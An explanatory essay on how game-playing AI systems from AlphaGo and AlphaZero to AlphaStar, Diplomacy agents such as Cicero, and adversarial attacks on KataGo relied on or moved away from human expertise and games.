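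People also designed the network's inputs. Besides the stones, these included the number of empty points next to each group, the number of stones a move would capture, and whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board. To show roughly how much this knowledge helped, the team gave one network only the stones and how recently each had been played. Combined with AlphaGo's search, this network won 34 percent of its games against the version with all the inputs, a gap of about 115 rating points.

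DeepMind then improved a copy of the policy network by self-play. When both played without search, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. But AlphaGo, which did use search, played better with the original. The team thought this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the copy to find the single best one. A search needs several good candidates to compare, so human examples remained useful after self-play had produced a stronger player.

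Human games were much less useful for training the value network. Predicting even odds for every game would give an error of 0.25. A network trained on the KGS games had an error of 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorized the results. Its 29.4 million training positions came from only 160,000 games, so it had few results to learn from. The team instead had the improved policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234. AlphaGo therefore learned which moves to consider mostly from people, and learned how good the resulting positions were mostly from self-play.

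### Fan Hui and the professionals' forecasts

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match. Fan won two of the five faster, informal games played on the same days. DeepMind announced the result the following January, and professionals began searching the games for weaknesses in AlphaGo's play. They found errors that suggested it lacked awareness of the whole board, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. The professional Myungwan Kim told SiliconANGLE that AlphaGo did not seem to understand the value of the initiative.

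AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 and won the match 4 to 1. Professionals had given the program a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game, as AlphaGo contributor Chris Maddison recalled in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. With a 10 percent chance in each game, it would win at least four games out of five about once in 2,200 matches.

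The professionals' criticisms may well have been correct, but the program had changed. DeepMind later rated the March version 595 points above the October one, a gap at which the older version would be expected to win about 3% of its games against the newer. Lee admitted in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory. Fan was a weaker player than Lee and many of the forecasters, but he had a better idea of how strong the program would be. He told AFP, in *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), that Lee would face a much stronger machine than the one he had played. He could not say more because DeepMind had sworn him to secrecy.

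DeepMind hired Fan as an adviser after his defeat, and he provided a "sanity check" on Go theory, according to MDWiki's *Fan Hui*. Quartz reported that he played AlphaGo nearly every day for a year to study how it worked. According to MIT Technology Review's review of a documentary about AlphaGo, he also helped evaluate and strengthen the program, and the team tried to diagnose rare flaws before the match with Lee. Joel Benjamin had done similar work for Deep Blue, whose programmers could turn his advice into a weighted rule. AlphaGo's networks had no such rules to edit, so the programmers could find a flaw without knowing how to remove it.

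### Moves 37 and 78

In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, closer to the center than convention recommended. The commentators on the English broadcast at first wondered whether it was a mistake. Fan called it strange but beautiful, and Maddison cited it as an example of AlphaGo's disregard for conventional wisdom.

The win alone does not prove that the move was good, since a Go game has many moves and Maddison himself said it was hard to tell which were decisive. For a more careful judgment, DeepMind asked Fan and two of the highest-ranked professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, to analyze the five games. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) describes their analysis, which drew on AlphaGo's own assessments during play. As with TD-Gammon's rollouts, the experts were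 judging the program's moves partly on evidence from the program itself.

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commenting on the first game, had trouble even working out who was ahead, which surprised DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (Byford, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). Fan could judge the position more easily because he knew how AlphaGo behaved. When it played a safe move at move 80 of that game, he wrote "Statement of victory!" in his notebook. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 74 percent, which confirmed his impression. The program had learned to win by any margin, so once ahead it gave up points to make the result more certain. A commentator who did not know this could easily have taken such moves for mistakes.

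Lee's only win came in the fourth game, after a 78th move that professionals named "God's Touch". AlphaGo had put the chance of anyone playing it at one in ten thousand. Its policy network had learned to predict moves from human games, and people hardly ever play a move like this one. The search explores a move less when the network gives it a low probability.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Shortly after the match, Maddison said the team did not yet know exactly which weakness had cost AlphaGo the game. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June that the team had fixed it. Lee was clearly the weaker player in the match, but he found a flaw that the team and its adviser had not removed. Other players later found flaws in much stronger Go programs.

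### How AlphaGo Zero learned

After AlphaGo's first win over Lee, Hassabis told Byford that DeepMind would soon try to train it without human games. He said this would not make the program stronger, but would be a case of "pure learning". The result was AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its single network both proposes moves and estimates who will win. The network starts with random weights and improves by repeating a loop. It proposes moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns from the search and from the result of the game.

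Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 60 percent, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. The search runs a series of simulations, each of which follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a new one and asks the network to evaluate it. At each step, it picks the move with the highest total of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. Q, which starts at 0, is the average value of the positions the move has led to, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The second term favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. The real program weights this term by a constant, which is set to 1 here.

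For simplicity, assume that A always leads to positions worth 0.1 and B to positions worth 0.6. The first two simulations try A, the network's favourite. At the third, A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × √2/3, or about 0.38, and B's is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so the search tries B. It finds the better positions there and chooses B again in the next seven simulations.

| Move | Network's proposal | Value found by the search | Simulations out of 10 | Search's recommendation |
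|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1 | 2 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 8 | 80% |
| C | 10% | not tried | 0 | 0% |

The program then plays a move, usually B, and continues until the game ends. Training changes the weights to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's estimate for the position and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sum runs over the moves, with π as the search's recommendation and p as the network's proposal. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) If the network's estimate was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first part of the error is 0.8², or 0.64, so training raises the estimate. The second part is about 1.07. If the network moves 10 percentage points from A to B, it falls to about 0.87.

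The next time this position comes up, the search starts with a better proposal and can spend more of its simulations on what happens after B. The search then gives the network better recommendations to learn from. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

The search replaced the expert as the source of examples. When the team later trained a network on human games for comparison, it used almost the same formula and set π to 1 for the move the person had played. For learning moves, supervised learning and AlphaGo Zero's self-play therefore differed mainly in whether a person or the search supplied the labels.

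Go has no dice to vary the training games, so AlphaGo Zero added its own randomness. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it picked moves at random, in proportion to how strongly the search recommended them, instead of always playing the top choice. It also added random noise to the network's proposals, so that even moves the network rated poorly would sometimes be tried. Testing was automatic too. A new network replaced the best one so far only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games between them.

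After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, under the same time limits as that match, and won all 100. It had rediscovered many standard corner sequences and come to prefer some that professionals did not know. But it learned much of the game in a different order from people. Ladders are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

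### The same network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo, so the score of 100 to 0 does not show how much human games had held AlphaGo back. The team therefore trained a second network with the same design on the KGS games. The table compares how well the two networks predicted moves and results in games between professionals, which neither had trained on.

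| Training | Professionals' moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |

The self-play network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network, but it predicted the winners of games more accurately. (One sentence of the manuscript says that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but the figures show the opposite.) The human-trained network was the stronger player at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. The team based this comparison on ratings from fast games and did not report a match score between the two. Tesauro had found the same pattern in backgammon.

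This is good evidence that self-play can beat imitation, but the self-play network had better training data. The KGS games were by amateurs, and each position came with only the move played. Self-play supplied millions of games in which search guided every move. The comparison also leaves out training that starts with human games and continues with self-play.

AlphaGo Master came closest to that. It used the same kind of network, search and self-play as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the earlier versions' hand-designed inputs. It also kept their rollouts, fast simulated games that helped evaluate positions. In January 2017, it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

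| Version | Human games in training | Hand-designed inputs and rollouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | No | 5,185 |

The biggest improvement, 1,119 Elo points, came between the March 2016 version and Master, while DeepMind was still using human games. Much of it was probably due to the new network, since two changes to the network's design added around 600 points each in a separate test. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master and beat it by 89 games to 11, close to what the Elo formula predicts. But AlphaGo Zero had dropped the human games, the special inputs and the rollouts together, so the match does not show how much each had held the program back. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that programs based on reinforcement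 learning, or learning from rewards such as wins, could perform much better than those relying on human expertise (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). But Master, which used both, was already superhuman.

Experts were still useful for measuring these programs, even when their moves were no longer needed as examples. Without games against people, AlphaGo's ratings would have been unrealistically high, so the team included its matches against Fan and Lee to anchor the scale. Fan is also a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, which credits him with advising on the project and helping to design the program's evaluation.

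### AlphaZero and the choices people still made

AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each. It had no opening book, endgame database or hand-written evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's specialized AI processors generated the training games. The fully trained versions then played 100 games against each opponent.

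| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. During training, AlphaZero found all 12 of the most common human openings on its own.

People no longer told the program what makes a position good, but they still made several choices:

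- **Rules.** Programmers supplied the rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move and to recognize the end of a game. They also decided that very long chess and shogi games would count as draws.
- **Board encoding.** The network received the board as a stack of grids, one for each type of piece, with extra grids for such things as the right to castle. The stack also included the previous seven positions.
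- **Network.** AlphaGo Zero's design came from image recognition. It suits Go, where the same local pattern means much the same anywhere on the board, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move.
- **Search settings.** An automatic procedure had tuned these for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero used the same ones for all three games. People adjusted only the amount of random noise, according to the typical number of legal moves.

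The encoding of moves did not seem to matter much. When the team described chess and shogi moves to the network as a plain list instead of a stack of grids, training was slower but the final result was almost the same. AlphaGo Zero had also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. AlphaZero did not use this, because it is not true of chess.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

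People also chose the match conditions, and chess programmers objected to them. Each side had a fixed one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said this was far too little memory for so many threads. He added that the version was a year old and that the fixed time per move made Stockfish's time management useless, since it could not save time for critical positions. Others complained that it had no opening book. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware, so nobody could define what equal computing power would be.

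DeepMind answered many of these objections in a December 2018 paper in *Science*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

The critics were right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage. AlphaZero scored 64 percent in that match, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. In the longer match it was still ahead, but it scored 57.45 percent, a lead of about 52 points. The difference between the two scores is probably too large to be due to chance.

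DeepMind organized both matches and did not release AlphaZero. More independent evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, which used the same method. In 2019, it beat a current version of Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a loss that DeepMind's settings could not explain.

### MuZero and the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also learned without human games, and its search did not use the rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the exact position after each move. MuZero's network instead turns the current position into a list of numbers and learns to predict how the list will change after a move. The search can then look several moves ahead by predicting one list from another. The lists only have to be good enough for the network to predict what the search will recommend and who will win, so they need not describe the board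 in a way that a person could read.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. It also achieved record results on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

MuZero's training still relied on the rules, however. In the board games, a conventional program written by people listed the legal moves in the actual position, carried out the move MuZero chose and determined the winner. MuZero could learn to predict the consequences of its moves because this program produced the real consequences and always determined the result correctly.

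## StarCraft and Diplomacy: games in which human data still mattered

In 2019, the year it introduced MuZero, DeepMind built AlphaStar, a program that hardly worked without data from human games. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Two years later, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained an agent from scratch for Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. The agent became very good at playing with copies of itself but did badly among agents that had learned from people.

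### Why self-play gets stuck in StarCraft

StarCraft players choose one of three "races", each with its own units, and see only what is near their forces. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and the win or loss came only after thousands of steps. Plaat points out that an early decision about which units to build may show its effect only when the armies meet much later.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues use flying units to illustrate the problem. If a network that has learned to build and use ground units well tries flying units, it will handle them badly at first and lose more games, so training will teach it to stop building them. It would discover that flying units can be better only if it happened to build and control them properly over thousands of steps. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's search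 had helped with this kind of problem by trying out moves the network underrated. AlphaStar did not search ahead, and the game itself rewarded it only for the final result.

### Three uses of human games

DeepMind first trained a network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. It then refined the network on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Without further training, networks trained this way ranked above 84 percent of human players online.

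AlphaStar then improved by playing against versions of itself, and human games influenced this stage in three ways. First, it started from the imitation network. Second, it was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from that network's, which encouraged a version that had almost stopped building flying units to keep building them occasionally. Third, it often received a statistic summarizing the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. It could earn extra rewards for following that strategy, so if the player had built flying units early, AlphaStar practised doing the same, even if another strategy would have won more games at that stage. The team needed knowledge of StarCraft to decide what the statistic should contain.

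An ablation measured how much each of these contributed.

| Use of human games | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for further training | 1,020 |
| Starting point and penalty | 1,400 |
| Starting point, penalty and statistic | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that does nothing is rated 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418. So AlphaStar trained without human games was weaker than an opponent meant for beginners.

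When the human games served only as a starting point, further training added just 84 points over imitation alone. The penalty for departing from human play added another 380. Most of the benefit of further training therefore appeared only with the penalty, although the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the components.

The ablation was limited to one map, one race and 10^10 training steps. At the team's reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, that takes a little over two days, while the full agents trained for 44. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that human games made learning much faster, but weaker evidence that AlphaStar needed them, because a longer run or better exploration might have closed some of the gap. DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), nevertheless put the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge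 at almost zero.

### A league of opponents that look for weaknesses

Self-play in StarCraft can also get stuck in cycles. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program that trains only against its latest version may keep switching among the three without getting better. Playing against all earlier versions helps, but it wastes many games on opponents the program already beats easily.

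DeepMind's solution was a league in which the program played its most difficult opponents most often. One version of the rule for choosing opponents picks each one in proportion to (1 − x)^p, where x is the fraction of games the program wins against that opponent and p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the program beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it would play 71 percent of its games against the third opponent and 1 percent against the first.

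The league also contained "exploiters", agents that trained to find weaknesses in other agents and did not need to play well all round. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to improve. League exploiters trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents kept playing against its strategy until they learned to counter it. The 1,540-point version in the ablation had no exploiters. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

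This automated much of the work that Joel Benjamin had done for Deep Blue when he played practice games and wrote down its mistakes. But the exploiters still depended on people, because they started from the imitation network, and main exploiters were reset to it each time they added a copy of themselves to the league. The team separately tested the main agents against 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early cannon attack.

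AlphaStar still had some weaknesses. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said in DeepMind's October post that he could still spot some of them. The official test could not show how serious they were, because AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's online service, where opponents had little chance to study it over many games.

### Dario Wünsch and the limits on speed

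AlphaStar also needed an expert to decide what would count as a fair game, which board games had hardly required. The question arose because a computer can click faster and more accurately than any person.

In its first matches, in December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Komincz and Dario Wünsch, 5–0 each, though Wünsch was not playing his usual race. In a January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, DeepMind attributed the wins to better strategic decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with Komincz's 390. But DeepMind clarified a few days later that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and a few seconds of very fast control can decide a battle. AlphaStar had also seen all visible units at once, while people have to move a camera around the map. A prototype that had to use a camera, trained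 for only seven days, lost to Komincz.

Wünsch then helped DeepMind set stricter limits for the final version, which had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. In a statement published with the results, he judged the games fair and called the program's control excellent, but wrote that "it doesn't feel superhuman". He was also a co-author of the paper, so his approval was not independent. Still, game results could not have shown whether the games were fair, because a program with an unfair advantage wins more games.

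Under these limits, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. This performance was not superhuman by the definition used for chess and Go. AlphaStar's best rating, with the Protoss race, was 6,275, slightly below Wünsch's rating of about 6,335.

### Conventions that self-play cannot discover

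More computing power might eventually have made human games unnecessary in StarCraft. In Diplomacy, it would not be enough.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can attack a neighbouring region or support another unit's attack, even if that unit belongs to a different player. Two units of equal strength usually block each other, so players need allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

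Suppose England and France each have a unit next to Belgium, which a single German unit defends. They can take Belgium if one attacks and the other supports that attack.

| | France attacks | France supports England |
|---|---|---|
| England attacks | Both fail | England takes Belgium |
| England supports France | France takes Belgium | Nothing happens |

There are two equally good solutions. In self-play from a random start, one happens to work slightly more often early on. Each side learns to expect it, which makes it work more often still, until it becomes a convention, like driving on the left or the right. If an English player who has learned to attack meets a French player who has also learned to attack, both fail. The program will not learn which convention people use from more self-play, because the rules don't determine it.

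Chess and Go do not have this problem because they have two players with directly opposed interests. In a balanced game of this kind, the theoretically best strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee disappears when there are more than two players who can help one another. Language is an extreme case of the problem, since agents that invented their own way of negotiating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

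### DORA among agents trained on human games

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games before any self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, the first agent to learn the seven-player game with no human data.

DORA first had to solve an exploration problem like AlphaStar's. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn. In one example, only two of Austria's possible actions would drive back a French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. Earlier programs for games this large had relied on human examples or, in OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, on extra rewards that experts designed. DORA instead generated new actions by taking ones that already looked good and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.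 In a two-player version of Diplomacy, this raised its rating from 927 to 1,023.

It worked very well in that version, where nobody has allies. DORA scored 87 percent in 26 games against top players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. The players had been free to practise against it first. Despite these superhuman results against people, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90 percent of their games.

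The results were different in the seven-player game. The researchers put one agent among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each has an expected score of 14.3 percent. SearchBot was one of the strongest earlier agents trained on human games. The "human-started agent" started with networks trained on human games, then learned from self-play.

| One agent | Among six copies of | Its score |
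|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot was nearly shut out when it played among six copies of DORA, which should not have happened if DORA were simply weak. The two DORA runs are even better evidence. They used the same method with different random numbers, so there is no reason to think that one had learned to play much better than the other. Yet each did badly among copies of the other, as one would expect if they had settled on different conventions.

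Agents can sometimes learn to cooperate with people without human data. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, cite work on the cooking game Overcooked in which self-play with a varied set of partners was enough to achieve this. They argue that this cannot work for something like language, which has far too many possible conventions for an agent to practise them all.

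### Keeping self-play close to people

Starting from human games does not fully solve the problem, because self-play can gradually lead the agent away from human conventions. Meta's next agent, Diplodocus, therefore used a penalty for departing from human play, as AlphaStar had. In its simplest form, the method gives each action a probability proportional to

τ × exp(Q/λ)

where τ is the probability that a network trained on human games gives the action, Q is the action's expected score, and λ sets how much human habits count. Suppose people support an ally 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent, but attacking would raise the expected score by 0.05. With λ = 0.1, exp(0.05/0.1) is about 1.65, so the probability of attacking rises only from 10 to about 15 percent. With λ = 0.01, it rises to 94 percent. Diplodocus assumed a range of values for the other players, some of whom would stick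 closely to human habits. For its own moves it mostly used a very small λ, which let it depart from those habits when there was something to gain.

In a test population of mostly human-like agents, DORA scored 13 percent. An agent that started from human games but had no penalty scored 15 percent, and two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. In AlphaStar's ablation, too, starting from human games had helped a little and the penalty had helped much more. But the penalty helped for different reasons in the two games. In StarCraft it mainly kept the program exploring, while in Diplomacy it kept the program's predictions about other players realistic.

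In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then tested the agents with real people. Sixty-two people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent whose identity was hidden. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, one version of Diplodocus came first, with an average score of 27 percent, and the other came third, with 26 percent. DORA came 32nd, with 13 percent. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

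The team also asked three expert players to judge the agents from anonymized games. All three rated DORA poorly, and one explained that it seemed to misjudge what people would probably do and did not allow for vindictiveness, which the scores alone could not have shown. But the experts were less reliable as judges of strength. Two considered the second version of Diplodocus very strong or exceptional, while the third called it "very weak", although it had averaged 26 percent over 50 games. Each expert saw only seven of its games, and no two saw the same ones.

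### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people had sent in about 40,000 online games. Cicero predicted what everyone would do, based on the board and the conversations, and then chose a plan for itself and its partner. The language model wrote a message to fit that plan, and filters rejected messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

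In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report Cicero's results in 40 games in an online league, where its opponents did not know they were playing against an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, which put it in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. The team notes that this was more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4 percent. But Cicero's six opponents share whatever it does not win, so it is fairer to compare its score with the average of 14.3 percent across all seven players. The result was strong but human-level, and Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

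Expert players were involved throughout the Cicero project. Three of them, Andrew Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra, were co-authors of the paper and provided knowledge of the game and labelled data. Experts wrote opening messages for Cicero to use as models of style, and in a blind comparison people preferred the resulting messages 73 percent of the time. Experts also labelled the examples used to test Cicero's filters and judged messages from three versions of the language model.

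| Information given to the model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and plan | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Perplexity, an automatic measure of how well a model predicts the messages people sent, improved only from 8.02 to 7.70, while the share of messages that experts considered high quality nearly doubled. Game results would have been little help in judging the messages. A game took up to two hours and needed six other people, and Cicero exchanged an average of 292 messages in each, so the final score could hardly show which messages were good.

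### Language models since 2025

Recent agents need less training on Diplomacy itself, but they start from language models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) adapted such a model to choose orders, and it beat Cicero with 1.5 percent as much training data. They present this mainly as a gain in efficiency over methods that generate huge numbers of games by search. The gain is real, but it does not show that the agent relied less on people.

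*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes how general language models can play full games without special training. At first the models left too many units standing still, perhaps because they had seen little writing about Diplomacy strategy. The researchers rewrote the instructions, telling the models to support their own attacks before those of their allies and warning them that leaving a unit in place nearly always wasted its turn. In one small model, the share of orders that left a unit in place fell from 58.9 to 40.8 percent, though this does not show that the model would do well against people. The researchers were again supplying strategic knowledge in words, as Norman Treloar had for Chinook, but no programmer had to turn it into code.

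Language models can now write programs that play StarCraft. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model one hour to write a bot for Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II, and improve it in practice games. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote a bot that won only 7 percent of its games against three of the strongest bots written by people, who had spent far longer than an hour on them. The test still depended on human expertise, because the models practiced against bots written by people and were scored on games against them. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the strongest of these bots.

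## Flaws in superhuman Go programs and who found them

Fan Hui helped DeepMind look for flaws in AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol later exposed one in public with move 78. Go programs are now so strong that people learn little about their flaws by playing ordinary games against them. In 2022, researchers therefore trained another program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Their program found a way to beat KataGo that a strong amateur then learned to use without a computer.

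David Wu created KataGo and published it in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and many professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a new network, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. Only the adversary learned, whereas in self-play both sides do. It trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The researchers let it submit any position to that network but not use the weights directly.

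The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first played an early version that did not search ahead. It moved on to stronger versions as it started winning. AlphaStar's exploiters had done similar work while AlphaStar was still training, but this adversary attacked a finished program.

The first adversary exploited a technicality. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass when the computer rules gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9 percent of its games, but only against KataGo playing without search. Go players were not impressed. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one member recalled that the researchers had received harsh criticism for this version and said that most of it was deserved.

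The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The second adversary needed about 14 percent of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and it no longer relied on the passing trick. These are its results against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
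|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128, and 10 million would take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Searching longer helped KataGo but did not remove the flaw. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. With a billion simulations, it still chose a losing move in all five.

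### A ring of stones

The adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a ring. From the centre outward, the position looks like this:

| Layer | Whose stones | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Adversary's | A small group that tempts KataGo to surround it |
| Ring | KataGo's | Surrounds the centre and connects back to itself |
| Outside | Adversary's | A loose net that cuts the ring off from KataGo's other stones |

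A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo's ring has 6 liberties and the net around it has 8. If each side fills one of the other's liberties per turn, the ring runs out first, so KataGo has to rescue it before then, but KataGo plays elsewhere.

Wu thinks KataGo counts the ring's liberties more than once. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he compared the network to a game of telephone, in which each point on the board can pass information only to its neighbours. A stone might receive "3 liberties to the east", add one of its own, and pass "4 liberties to the east" to the west. This gives the right count for a group with ends, but in a ring the message comes back to where it started and the count continues. After two rounds, the ring with 6 liberties seems to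 have 12, more than the net's 8.

Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly right. The best evidence is that the mistake depends on whether the ring closes. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone in a real game so that the ring no longer closed. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

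A typical game looks hopeless for the adversary until late. In one game the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved it just before move 189. According to the team's Go expert, even somebody who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99 percent until one move before it loses the ring.

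### A novice beats the adversary

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, won both his games against the adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, also novice level. KataGo wins easily when it avoids the trap. The project's page *Cyclic attack* includes games that the adversary lost by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

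So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle. The adversary's 97.3 percent score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would put it far above every human player, including the novices who beat it.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, wanted to know whether a person could use the same strategy. He was a strong amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He studied the adversary's games and played without computer help. The project's page *Human games* lists his results.

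| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 simulations per move | Won |
| Leela Zero, another self-play program | 100,000 simulations per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 simulations per move | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | Normal game | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot starts with nine extra stones | Won |

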